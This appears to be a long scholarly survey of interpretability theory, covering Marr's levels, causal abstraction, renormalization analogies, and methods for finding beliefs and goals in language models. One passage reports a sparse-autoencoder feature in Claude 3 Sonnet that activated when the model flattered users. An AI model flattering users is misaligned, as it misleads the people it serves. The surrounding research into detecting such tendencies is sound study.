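Several papers recommend Marr's levels for studying language models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) urges interpretability researchers to use them when designing and discussing studies, though it concedes that one study may not be able to cover all three. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that the levels apply only trivially to a trained network unless someone interprets it. Without an interpretation, we can only call the activation vectors the representations and the network's ordinary calculation the algorithm. In causal terms, this makes the network an abstraction of itself, so the algorithmic and implementation levels are the same.

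*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the training objective. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. Tests on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, supported this. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17 percent if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A two-variable causal model could record these errors, but explaining them requires the "why", which here is the training objective.

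Ku and colleagues' division of methods fits the causal picture less well. For the algorithmic level, they recommend behavioral evidence such as error patterns, similarity judgments and word associations. They place activation patching at the implementation level, but patching is an interchange intervention that researchers use to test whether a network implements a given algorithm, so it connects the two levels. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur this boundary. They also report the view of some neural-network researchers that many aspects of human behavior may have no explanation in terms of function.

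In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues are closer to causal abstraction. They accept causal models as algorithmic descriptions and regard abstraction as a way to test them against a network. They also add a level of "primitives", basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms, though they admit that this level and the algorithmic level use similar vocabulary. In a chain of causal models, the level of primitives is one more model between the algorithm and the network.

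Their main example is recalling facts, such as the capital of France. In the algorithm they outline, the model raises the scores of words associated with France, of words associated with capitals, and of words associated with both together. It then combines these scores and picks the highest-scoring word. Suppose a researcher replaces the scores for France with scores for Germany and changes nothing else. Berlin now gets a boost from the country scores and the capital scores, while Paris gets one from the capital scores and the scores for the two together. The outline doesn't specify which boost is larger, so it doesn't predict the answer, and no swap of this kind could refute it. Vilas and colleagues accept such outlines as useful starting points, and they also want findings at each level to constrain the others. For example, a researcher should not credit a network with solving a problem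 that its architecture cannot solve. This makes even the computational level less independent than Marr suggested.

The two proposals also disagree about what the computational level of a language model is. For Ku and colleagues, it begins with next-token prediction. Vilas and colleagues define a separate problem for each ability, and they explain that a model recalls facts because its users expect truthful information. If a falsehood is more common than the truth in the training text, next-token prediction favors the falsehood, which is an error in the recall problem. An exact two-variable model of the network would show which answer the network gives, but not which problem it is meant to solve.

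## Coarse-graining in physics compared with abstraction of networks

Physicists also replace detailed models with coarser ones, and in some cases they can work out in advance which details will stop mattering. Interpretability researchers usually find this out afterward, by testing a map on one network. Several groups have tried to apply the physicists' method to neural networks, with mixed results.

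### From a gas to a chain of spins

A complete description of the gas in a box lists the position and velocity of perhaps 10²³ molecules. The usual description gives only temperature, pressure and volume. It is coarse-grained, meaning that it treats all molecular states with the same three values as one state.

Whether a coarse description is good depends on what someone wants to know. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give the example of predicting whether Alice will burn her finger if she touches a liquid. The liquid's temperature contains nearly all the information about the particles that bears on this question, but it would be useless for predicting where a particular molecule will be.

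Renormalization repeats a coarse-graining step and tracks how the parameters of the description change. One can do this exactly for the one-dimensional Ising chain, a simplified model of a magnet. The chain is a row of spins, each +1 or −1, and neighboring spins tend to agree, with a strength set by the coupling K. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(K·S), where S is the sum of the products of neighboring spins.

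To remove every second spin, take one spin s with neighbors a and b. It contributes a factor of e^(K·s·(a + b)), which we add up over s = +1 and s = −1:

- If a and b agree, the sum is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), which is 2 cosh 2K.
- If they disagree, a + b is 0 and the sum is 2.

Removing s therefore leaves a and b with a tendency to agree, by a factor of cosh 2K. A direct coupling K' between them would favor agreement by a factor of e^(2K'). The two factors are equal if e^(2K') = cosh 2K, which one can rewrite as

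tanh K' = tanh² K.

For K = 1, cosh 2 is about 3.76, so K' is about 0.66. The result is another Ising chain, with half as many spins, twice the spacing and a weaker coupling. Repeating the step gives couplings of 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.01.

The surviving spins have exactly the same probabilities in the new chain as in the old one, even if an experimenter holds one of them at +1.

### Fixed points, relevance and universality

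A fixed point is a set of parameter values that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has two fixed points, one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite K, where they all agree. Repeating the step shrinks any finite coupling toward 0, so two spins that are far enough apart are practically independent whatever the coupling was. Chains with K = 1 and K = 3 differ greatly at short distances, but the difference disappears at large distances.

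When a model has several parameters, coarse-graining can make some grow while others shrink. Lin and colleagues describe a toy model of images with parameters y0 for the brightness itself, y1 for how sharply brightness changes from point to point, and y2, y3 and so on for finer variation. Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels multiplies y_i by b^(2−2i). For b = 2, each round multiplies y0 by 4, leaves y1 unchanged, and divides y2 by 4 and y3 by 16. After five rounds, y2 is about a thousandth of its original value.

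Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under the coarse-graining step, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same. Lin and colleagues count y1 as relevant too. The exponent 2 − 2i determines these labels, so no images are needed to assign them.

Systems with different details can approach the same fixed point and so behave alike on large scales, which is called universality. For example, as a fluid nears its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapor shrinks roughly as the 0.33 power of the distance from that temperature. The magnetization of certain magnets shrinks with the same power as they near their own critical temperature.

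In an abstraction test, a high IIA is evidence that some differences between activations don't affect the answer in one network. The exponents go further by explaining why fine variation stops mattering for every ensemble of images that the model covers, including those nobody has examined.

### Batterman on multiple realization

The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that multiple realization, which Fodor used against reduction, is a case of universality. He separates the question of why one system behaves as it does from the question of why many different systems behave in the same way. A molecular account of a fluid and an atomic account of a magnet each explain how one system behaves, but even together they do not explain why the two behave alike. Renormalization explains this by showing that the differences between the fluid and the magnet are irrelevant quantities.

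If that is right, physics can explain why the items on a long list of realizations belong together. But Batterman's best cases are all physical. Nobody has written down a renormalization step for money or pain, so the argument shows what an explanation of their multiple realization could look like but doesn't provide one.

In the equality task, a trained network's weights are enough, at least in principle, to explain why that network compares pairs. Explaining why networks trained from different random starting points would all end up comparing pairs requires more than any single set of weights.

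### Butterfield on emergence and reduction

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that emergence is compatible with reduction. Universality might seem to be evidence against reduction, since the large-scale behavior seems to have little to do with what the systems consist of. He defines emergence as behavior that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, such as a system's parts, and reduction as, roughly, Nagel's deduction with added definitions. The two seem to conflict because a valid deduction adds no new content. He resolves this by taking some parameter N, often the number of parts, to infinity before making the deduction.

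One of his examples goes back to Poincaré's roulette wheel. Suppose a wheel has N red and N black pockets of equal size, in alternation, and a badly made wheel favors one side, so that the chance of stopping at a point rises steadily from zero as one goes around. If the first pocket is red, a short calculation gives a probability of red of

1/2 − 1/(4N).

With one pocket of each color the probability is 0.25, with 18 it is 0.486, and with 1,000 it is 0.49975. Other smooth biases give different probabilities, but these also approach 1/2 as the number of pockets grows. In the limit, the details of the bias make no difference, and we can deduce this from the low-level description of the wheel.

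No real wheel has infinitely many pockets, so Butterfield adds that a weaker version of the behavior appears at finite N, and that only this version is physically real. A casino needs the probability to be close to 1/2 for any reasonable bias, and 18 pockets are enough for that. He makes the same two claims about phase transitions, which are perfectly sharp in statistical mechanics only for infinite systems.

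He also explains why it isn't enough to say that the low-level facts determine the high-level ones, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. Supervenience allows a property to be realized in any mixture of ways, whereas taking a limit provides some control over the mixture by showing how the different realizations come to have the same effect. His companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), argues that emergence and supervenience can each occur without the other.

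Sticker accepts Butterfield's reconciliation but objects that a limit doesn't identify the source of the novelty. The wheel gives this objection some support, because the result depends on the alternation of colors as well as on N. If all the red pockets were together, adding more pockets would change nothing.

Butterfield's argument also supports people who accept the six-step deduction of the circuit and still think the abstraction vindicates it. But it doesn't follow that every deducible circuit describes something novel and robust.

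### The two kinds of map compared

| | Removing spins from the chain | Mapping the network to the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States merged | Both values of each removed spin | (1, 0) and (0, 1), among others |
| What must agree | Probabilities for the surviving spins | The result of every intervention covered |
| Choice of map | Fixed before anyone knows K | Made to fit a proposed algorithm |
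| Result | Another Ising chain | A logic circuit, no longer a ReLU network |
| Next step | Repeat the same step | Find a new map |
| What one learns | What happens for every K | Whether one circuit fits one network |

The first two rows describe a real similarity, since both fields use a many-to-one map and require the coarse model to give the same results as the detailed one. The other rows concern where the map comes from. Méloux and colleagues observe that existing tests of causal abstraction largely leave the choice of relevant variables to the modeler. A rotation that researchers learn for one network also doesn't show them what to do with the next.

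Because the coarse-grained model has the same form as the original, the equation for K' can be applied repeatedly to its own output, so one calculation covers every scale. Causal abstractions also compose, but the map from the circuit to the two-variable model differs from the one that led to the circuit, and no parameter can be tracked across the steps.

The contrast is less sharp outside one dimension. On a square grid, removing spins creates new couplings among several spins at once, so the model no longer has exactly the same form and physicists have to approximate. In a method that Leo Kadanoff introduced, they choose the parameters of the coarse-graining step to minimize an error, which is similar to fitting a rotation. Physicists also decide what to preserve. They usually have a good reason to preserve large-scale behavior, since instruments measure it, and they can use distance to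 order details from fine to coarse, whereas a network's activations have no such natural ordering.

One advantage of exact abstraction is that it merges only states that have identical effects on the answer. In physics, an irrelevant quantity normally has some effect at any finite scale, although that effect shrinks as the scale grows.

### An exact mapping to deep learning

In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), Mehta and Schwab made the best-known attempt to connect renormalization with deep learning. They considered restricted Boltzmann machines, networks in which a layer of hidden units learns to model the statistics of a layer of visible units, such as the pixels of an image. Researchers can stack these machines, so that one machine's hidden units become the next one's visible units. Kadanoff's method has a similar structure, with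 a layer of coarse spins coupled to the original ones.

The mapping itself is short. Let v be a state of the visible units and h a state of the hidden ones. H(v) is the energy function that describes the data, and E(v, h) is the machine's energy function. Mehta and Schwab define the coupling in Kadanoff's method as

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h).

Kadanoff's method gets the probabilities of the coarse spins by summing e^(T − H) over all the visible states. With this definition, T − H equals −E, and summing e^(−E) over the same states gives the probabilities of the machine's hidden units, so the two sets of probabilities agree. Mehta and Schwab note that this correspondence holds for any Boltzmann machine, whatever the form of E. It therefore can't show that training makes the hidden units keep large-scale features and discard small ones.

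They also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a 40 × 40 Ising grid just above its critical temperature. The design did not specify which spins were neighbors, yet each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the grid, and the patches grew from layer to layer, much as in block renormalization. They could reconstruct the rough appearance of individual samples from the 25 units at the top. This is suggestive, but the training included a penalty that favored few connections, and nearby spins in an Ising grid are the most strongly correlated, so any sparse compression of such data might produce local patches.

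Lin and colleagues objected to the theory. Kadanoff's method chooses the coupling so that the coarse system has the same free energy as the original. Free energy is a single number, and they showed that two models can share it and still give the visible units different probabilities. In a small instance of their construction, a visible unit v is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One can add a hidden variable so that the free energy stays the same but v is 0 three quarters of the time, which means the machine has failed to learn the data.

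Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied, in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, that they had never claimed otherwise. An exact step must satisfy a stronger requirement, the trace condition, under which e^T must sum to 1 over the hidden states for each visible state. In the small instance above, the sum is 1.5 for v = 0 and 0.5 for v = 1, so the counterexample violates the condition. Schwab and Mehta admitted that their 2014 paper had wrongly stated that the condition was equivalent to equal free energies, and thought this might have caused the misunderstanding.

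The reply answers the counterexample but not a further objection from Lin and colleagues, that the trace condition also holds if the hidden system has nothing to do with the visible one. By that standard, they wrote, one could claim that "a cat in a thermal bath is a renormalized dog". They hold that renormalization requires someone to specify which features are worth keeping, and that a machine that learns only the statistics of its data has no such specification.

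They seem to be right about this. The mapping is algebraically correct, but the condition it satisfies is too weak to capture what makes renormalization explanatory. Unrestricted alignment maps have the same weakness.

### Derivations and analogies since 2025

Of the recent work, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, come closest to what physicists do. They study very wide networks with weak non-linear corrections. One can break down the function that such a network learns into patterns, ordered from easy to hard. In many datasets the strength of the kth pattern falls as a power of k. If it falls as 1/k² and the training noise is set to 1, a network trained on P examples reproduces a share of the kth pattern equal to

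(1/k²) / (1/k² + 1/P).

With 10,000 examples, the network learns 99 percent of the 10th pattern, half of the 100th and 1 percent of the 1,000th. The renormalization step removes the hardest patterns, which the network can't learn anyway, and rescales the rest.

The step lets Peraza Coppola and colleagues classify corrections as relevant or irrelevant. Within their class of models, a correction from finite width or a changed training objective fades as the amount of data grows, and the networks approach a common fixed point. The fixed point becomes unstable if too much of the target function lies in the hard patterns. The derivation isn't a rigorous theorem because it uses approximations, some of which they checked numerically, but it explains why certain details stop mattering.

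Those details affect learning curves, which show how error falls as the amount of data increases. The theory does not specify which activations inside a trained network count as the same state, or predict what would happen if someone swapped them. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also acknowledge that deep learning has no precise notion of scale, let alone a canonical one.

Other work uses the procedure without the derivation. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. It merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks and tracks how two coupling parameters change. The rule connecting the old parameters to the new ones is a linear fit to measurements, whereas the Ising chain's rule for K' follows from the model and so also covers couplings that nobody has measured. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG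 on Exponential Family* (2026) starts from what it calls an "intuitive similarity" between the way a network compresses data and the way statistical physics moves from microscopic to macroscopic descriptions. It considers only data from one family of distributions and networks trained by simulated annealing, an unusual method.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out an ambitious research agenda for interpretability. It calls for tools that find a network's own scales, rank features by relevance at each scale, and guarantee, or at least diagnose, when finer detail is safe to ignore. It doesn't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. The size of a sparse autoencoder, for example, acts as a scale that the researcher sets. A small autoencoder may find one feature for "scientist", which a larger one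 splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues want the researcher's scale to respect the finest structure that the network has learned, and they treat finding that structure as an open problem. The paper does not yet provide the guarantees it aims for.

### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis: most details of a system have no influence far away, a small summary captures whatever influence remains, and many different learning systems will discover the same summaries. If so, researchers could look for variables determined by the structure of the world, without first guessing which algorithm a network implements.

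Part of this is a hypothesis about what learning systems do, but Wentworth and David Lorell have proved mathematical results about when two summaries must agree. In the simplest case, suppose a variable R can be worked out exactly from either of two parts of a system, and let M be any variable that makes the two parts statistically independent once its value is known. Then M determines R. Once M is known, the values of R worked out from each part are independent but must always be equal, which is possible only if R is fixed. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately such an R, because it can be worked out from either half of the gas. Any description that accounts for the correlation between the halves must therefore contain the temperature, no matter who chose the description.

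B1 represents whether the left pair matches, which does not meet the condition because nobody can tell this from either object alone. The result therefore gives no reason to expect every learning system to represent it. Natural abstractions seem better suited to features of the world that leave traces in many places than to the intermediate steps of an algorithm. Even where the theorem applies, it is about information, so researchers would still need interventions to find out whether a network uses the variable.

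### What would explain irrelevance in a network

The equal weights on h1 and h2 explain why the hand-built network's output doesn't depend on which object in a pair is larger. But this explanation covers only one network, whose designers chose the weights. An explanation like those in physics would cover a whole class of trained networks and derive the irrelevance of this detail from what they have in common, such as architecture, data and training.

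To justify abstraction of networks the way physics justifies coarse-graining, researchers would need a coarse-graining rule that they can state before proposing an algorithm, and that turns a network's description into a coarser one of the same type. They would also need to derive that differences such as the one between (1, 0) and (0, 1) shrink under the rule, with a bound on how much effect remains in networks of realistic size. The derivation would have to cover interventions on activations, which the work on learning curves leaves out.

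Such a result would help people who hold any of the three views of what a passed test shows. Reductionists could derive a circuit for a kind of network instead of for one network at a time. Realists could prefer one map over others for a reason that doesn't depend on the algorithm it supports, and pragmatists could extend the license to networks that nobody has tested.

Researchers could test a proposed rule on the equality task by training a hundred new networks from different random starting points, applying the rule to each without adjustment, and running the swaps. If the same circuit passed in nearly all of them, and the failures stayed within the derived limit, the rule would have predicted what researchers now have to find separately for each network using distributed alignment search.

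## Beliefs and goals in language models as a test case

The variables in the equality circuit stand for simple facts, such as whether two objects match. People explain one another's actions, and often those of language models, by citing much richer states, mainly beliefs and desires. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to find a model's attitudes as well as its concepts. A system that believes an earthquake has occurred is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, though the concept of an earthquake may be active in both.

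### A causal model with a belief and a goal

Suppose a language model reads that a key is in one of two drawers, then chooses a drawer to open. Its instructions are either to get the key or to avoid it by opening the other drawer. A minimal causal model of this has five variables:

- E, the evidence, is 1 if the text puts the key in the left drawer and 0 if it puts the key in the right one.
- I, the instruction, is 1 for "get the key" and 0 for "avoid it".
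- B = E is the belief about where the key is.
- G = I is the goal.
- A = XNOR(B, G) is the action, 1 for opening the left drawer and 0 for opening the right one.

The last equation is a small instance of what Chalmers calls the belief-desire-action principle. Under this principle, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in a way that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

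A single action doesn't reveal both the belief B and the goal G. Someone who opens the left drawer may want the key and believe it is there, or may want to avoid the key and believe it is in the right drawer. Interventions can separate the two variables. In the base run for these tests, the text gives the key's location as "left", the instruction is to get the key, and the model opens the left drawer.

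| Intervention | Predicted action | What a failure would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set B to "right drawer" | Open right | The action doesn't depend on this state |
| Set G to "avoid the key" | Open right | The action doesn't depend on this state |
| Do both | Open left | Belief and goal combine in some other way |
| Change the text to "right" but hold B at "left" | Open left | The text affects the action by another route |
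| Take G from a run in which the text says "right" | Open left | The supposed goal also carries evidence |

The fourth test is demanding for a language model, because attention lets later layers go back to the text.

Even if a network passed all five tests, the tests would not determine how to label its variables. XNOR gives the same result if both of its inputs flip, so one could relabel every value of B and G as its opposite. The relabeled model describes a network that always believes the opposite of what it reads and wants the opposite of what its instructions say, yet it predicts the same action in every row of the table. Preferring the original labels requires a principle from outside causal abstraction, such as the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, under which an interpreter starts by assuming that the subject's beliefs about obvious matters are mostly true.

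A thermostat also fits a model much like this one. Its sensor sets one state, its dial sets another, and a comparison of the two switches the heating on or off. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, but he counts these as "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. Showing that a system has beliefs in a stronger sense would therefore take more than the five tests.

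### Criteria for representation

The three criteria for representation (information, use and possible misrepresentation) that Geiger, Harding and Icard applied to the equality circuit come from a 2023 paper by Jacqueline Harding.

Researchers usually use probes to test what information a model's activations contain. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But a probe that had learned the rules of Othello could reconstruct the board even if the activations recorded only the moves.

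Interventions test whether a model uses the information it encodes. When researchers changed Othello-GPT's activations to encode a white tile instead of a black one on one square, its moves suited the altered board. The first row of the drawer table describes the same kind of test.

The misrepresentation criterion is harder to apply. An experimenter can make B wrong by overwriting it, but people's beliefs are sometimes false without interference.

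### Why false beliefs require an imperfect abstraction

Suppose the network behaves as the belief-goal model predicts unless the text contains a negation. Given "The key is not in the right drawer", B's units take the state that normally goes with "right", and the network opens the right drawer. It seems natural to say the network falsely believes the key is there.

However, there is a more accurate high-level model. Let B* be 1 if the word "left" appears in the text and 0 otherwise, and let B* replace B in the equation for the action. This model predicts the network's behavior on every sentence, including the negated ones. In this model, the state represents whether the word "left" appears, and always does so correctly. The false belief exists only in the original, less accurate model.

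Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude more generally that inner states of this kind can misrepresent something only if we may sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one. As with the equality circuit, one reason to prefer it can be that a larger system corrects the network's errors. If the network opens the wrong drawer, finds it empty and then changes the state to the one for "left", that favors the original model. If it never corrects itself this way, perhaps it just responds to the word "left".

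The model with the highest IIA will often be one in which each error counts as a correct response to something else. Researchers who rank explanations by IIA alone will therefore have trouble finding any false beliefs.

Some philosophers would drop the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation need not mention error. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider the criterion redundant for beliefs, because any state that marks a claim as true or false could mark it wrongly. Both papers may be right about the list of criteria, but anyone who calls a particular belief false still has to explain why the state doesn't represent whatever it tracks perfectly.

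### How language models track characters' beliefs

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applied causal abstraction to the beliefs of characters in stories, rather than to the model's own beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The right answer to what Bob believes the bottle contains is "beer", but for the cup it is "unknown", because Bob didn't fill the cup or see Carla do it. Other stories add a statement about visibility, such as that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The prompt gives the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe.

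The researchers first measured how often various models answered correctly:

| Model | Visibility not mentioned | Visibility stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

They analyzed the first three, and ran the most detailed experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly. For stories that don't mention visibility, the proposed high-level model has four steps:

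1. Label each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. Store with each drink the labels of the character and object that go with it.
3. Look up the labels of the character and object in the question, and find the drink stored with the same pair. Retrieve that drink's label, "first" or "second".
4. Use this label to retrieve the drink's name.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the network stores one copy of a label at an earlier word, next to the information it may need. A second copy, at a later word, lets attention find the first and bring the information forward.

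One experiment tested the last step. In the base story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the question is about Carla's cup. In the source story, Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last position of the prompt from the source run into the base run. If those activations hold the drink's name, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they hold only the label "first", the network should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer". The answer was consistently "beer" when the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, and it was "tea" in all 80 cases when they copied activations from layers after 56. A directly transferred answer would be a poor explanation for "beer", because "beer" is not the answer to either story.

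The high-level model also predicts when a swap should have no effect. Swapping the labels at the characters and objects changes both copies, so they should still match and the answer should stay the same. Freezing the activations at the drinks during the swap should stop the copies from matching and change the answer to the other drink. Both predictions held, the second in layers 20 to 34.

Stories that state who can see whom seem to involve a third lookback. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 could change the model's output from "unknown" to the name of a drink, as could copying those of the question and answer after layer 31. In the layers between, the change required copying both, as one would expect if the two places hold matching labels. The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is the label of the character being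 observed.

This is careful evidence for an algorithm, but the algorithm contains no variable for Bob's belief. When the story doesn't mention visibility, step 3 finds the drink that Bob put in the bottle, so the same steps would answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Because each container is filled only once, a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. False beliefs appear only in BigToM, an existing set of stories on which the researchers could repeat only some of their experiments. There they found labels with similar roles in similar layers, but in different directions of the activation space, so a map fitted to one set of stories can't simply be carried over to the other.

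The study also doesn't test what the model itself believes. A model could represent Bob's belief without sharing it, just as a spreadsheet can list what each witness in a trial believes. To separate the model's own record of the cup from its record of Bob's belief, an experimenter could vary what Carla puts in the cup while Bob isn't looking. Only the model's own record should change. The experimenter could then try to swap each record without affecting the other.

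### Evidence about what a model itself takes to be true

One line of evidence comes from editing facts in a model. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They found a middle layer that was important for this answer and edited it so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit affected more than one sentence. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't produce "Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally make that connection.

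Other researchers have looked for a general state that marks sentences as true. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but on data without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even if the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

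A probe can also find the wrong property. Researchers need sentences they already know to be true or false, and on such sentences "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by most Westerners". Swaps between sentences from the same collection can't distinguish these properties either.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) added interventions. They asked a model whether a statement was true, changed its activations along a direction thought to represent truth, and checked whether its answers got worse. This tests whether the model uses the direction, but only in a task about truth. It doesn't show that the same state helps the model make other decisions, such as which drawer to open. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between closely related statements, such as affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Their results show how such a test works in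 earlier models, but not whether newer models behave the same way.

The Othello experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know the exact state of the board. But they cover only one game, and a model can produce legal moves without having the goal of winning.

### What would count as a goal or a plan

Goals are harder to find than beliefs. To train a probe, researchers need labeled examples, and they can label a sentence as true much more easily than they can label a model's goals. Chalmers concludes that probing doesn't obviously extend from belief-like states to goals.

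Sparse autoencoders don't need labels for training. In 2024, researchers used one with 34 million units on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified the corresponding activity in the model, Claude kept talking about the bridge. Another unit was active when Claude flattered its users. Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this unit may correspond to a behavioral tendency rather than a goal.

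The belief-goal model suggests a way to tell a goal from a simple habit, since only a goal's effects depend on what the system believes. Suppose that amplifying the unit makes Claude praise a user's essay. The researchers could then add to the prompt that this user hates praise and enjoys harsh criticism. If the unit encodes the goal of pleasing the user, amplifying it should now produce criticism, but if it encodes a habit of praising, amplifying it should still produce praise.

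A plan adds at least one intermediate step. In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges that moving its queen to f8 will probably win, and so adopts the goal of making that move. Replacing the judgment with one that favors a different move should change the second goal and the move, but not the goal of winning. Changing the first goal from winning to losing should make the program avoid the queen move without changing its judgment.

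To find a longer plan, researchers would have to locate a state that represents a later move, change it, and see whether the earlier moves change to prepare for the new one. The Othello interventions don't test for this, because editing a tile changes which moves suit the board, and this would happen even if the network represented nothing beyond its next move.

Goldstein and Levinstein approach the question from behavior, asking whether a language model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find that the model's behavior in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require, but that this evidence is not decisive.

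### What different theories of belief require

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. This requires a pattern in its behavior, but no particular inner structure. On this view, an abstraction map isn't necessary for belief, and failing to find one isn't evidence that the system lacks beliefs. A map could still help predict where the pattern will break down, as it does when the drawer network reads a negation.

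Fodor was a realist about beliefs, so for him the inner structure is essential. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss two of his conditions: the states must cause behavior, and reasoning with them must follow familiar patterns. Successful swaps are direct evidence for the first condition. The second requires a larger causal model where, for example, the beliefs "the key is in one of the two drawers" and "it is not in the right one" together cause the belief "it is in the left one".

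Fodor also thought that beliefs have parts that can be recombined, like the words of a sentence. The lookback study found something a little like this, since the researchers could swap a character's label without changing the object's. But the labels stand for order of appearance and contain nothing specific to Bob or the bottle.

Herrmann and Levinstein take a more practical position. They want to know when it is useful to treat a state inside a language model as a belief, and they propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

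| Standard | Requirement | In the drawer example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | A clear text about the left drawer sets B to 1 |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations | "Not in the right drawer" also sets B to 1 |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | The method that works for keys also works for cities |
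| Use | The model uses it as a belief when producing its output | Changing B changes which drawer the model opens |

A map that passes swaps on one task is good evidence of use on that task. It is also some evidence of accuracy, if ordinary inputs set B to the correct value. The other two standards, coherence and uniformity, require tests with new wordings and new subjects, and the results on negation are evidence that neither is met. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no single belief-like representation to look for.

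Chalmers has the more ambitious aim of building a system that lists all of a model's most important attitudes as they change, which he calls thought logging. A verified map for B would provide only one line of such a log, and someone had to think of the proposition before testing it. The map also may not determine what B is about. On a popular view of meaning, what a thought is about depends partly on its owner's environment. Someone on a distant planet whose rivers contain a different liquid would not be thinking about water, even if everything in their head were the same as in ours. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment in the interpretation, or settling for the part of the content that depends only on the system's internal states.

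He thinks attitudes can provide reasons and generalizations that an account of a model's algorithm would leave out. But he doesn't claim that they give the only good explanation of the model's behavior, and the algorithmic account may predict it better. His view is compatible with vindication in Woodward's sense, which requires only that the high-level explanation be no worse for the question it answers.

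### Consistency across tasks

In the equality task, conditional irrelevance had to hold for only one outcome, the yes-or-no answer. "The model believes the key is in the left drawer" has implications for many outcomes: which drawer the model opens, what it answers when asked where the key is, what it advises another person to do, and whether it concludes that the right drawer has no key. To justify attributing this belief, researchers would have to show that once B is fixed, the details it summarizes make no further difference to any of these outcomes. They would also have to use the same map for every outcome, because a separate map for each task would show only that each task has some state that controls it.

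Tests that use only one task can mistake a decision for a belief. If the instruction is always to get the key, B and A have the same value, so a state that means "open the left drawer" will pass every swap test designed for B. Researchers can distinguish the belief from the decision by varying the goal or by asking the model where the key is. Changing the belief should change both the action and the answer, while changing the decision should change only the action.

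Adding tasks also makes it harder to defend the relabeled model, which believes and wants the opposite of what we would expect. To fit the answers to "Where is the key?", it must also say the opposite of what it believes. No number of tasks strictly refutes it, but each one requires another perfect reversal. Charity is then much easier to defend, because the ordinary labels need no reversals.

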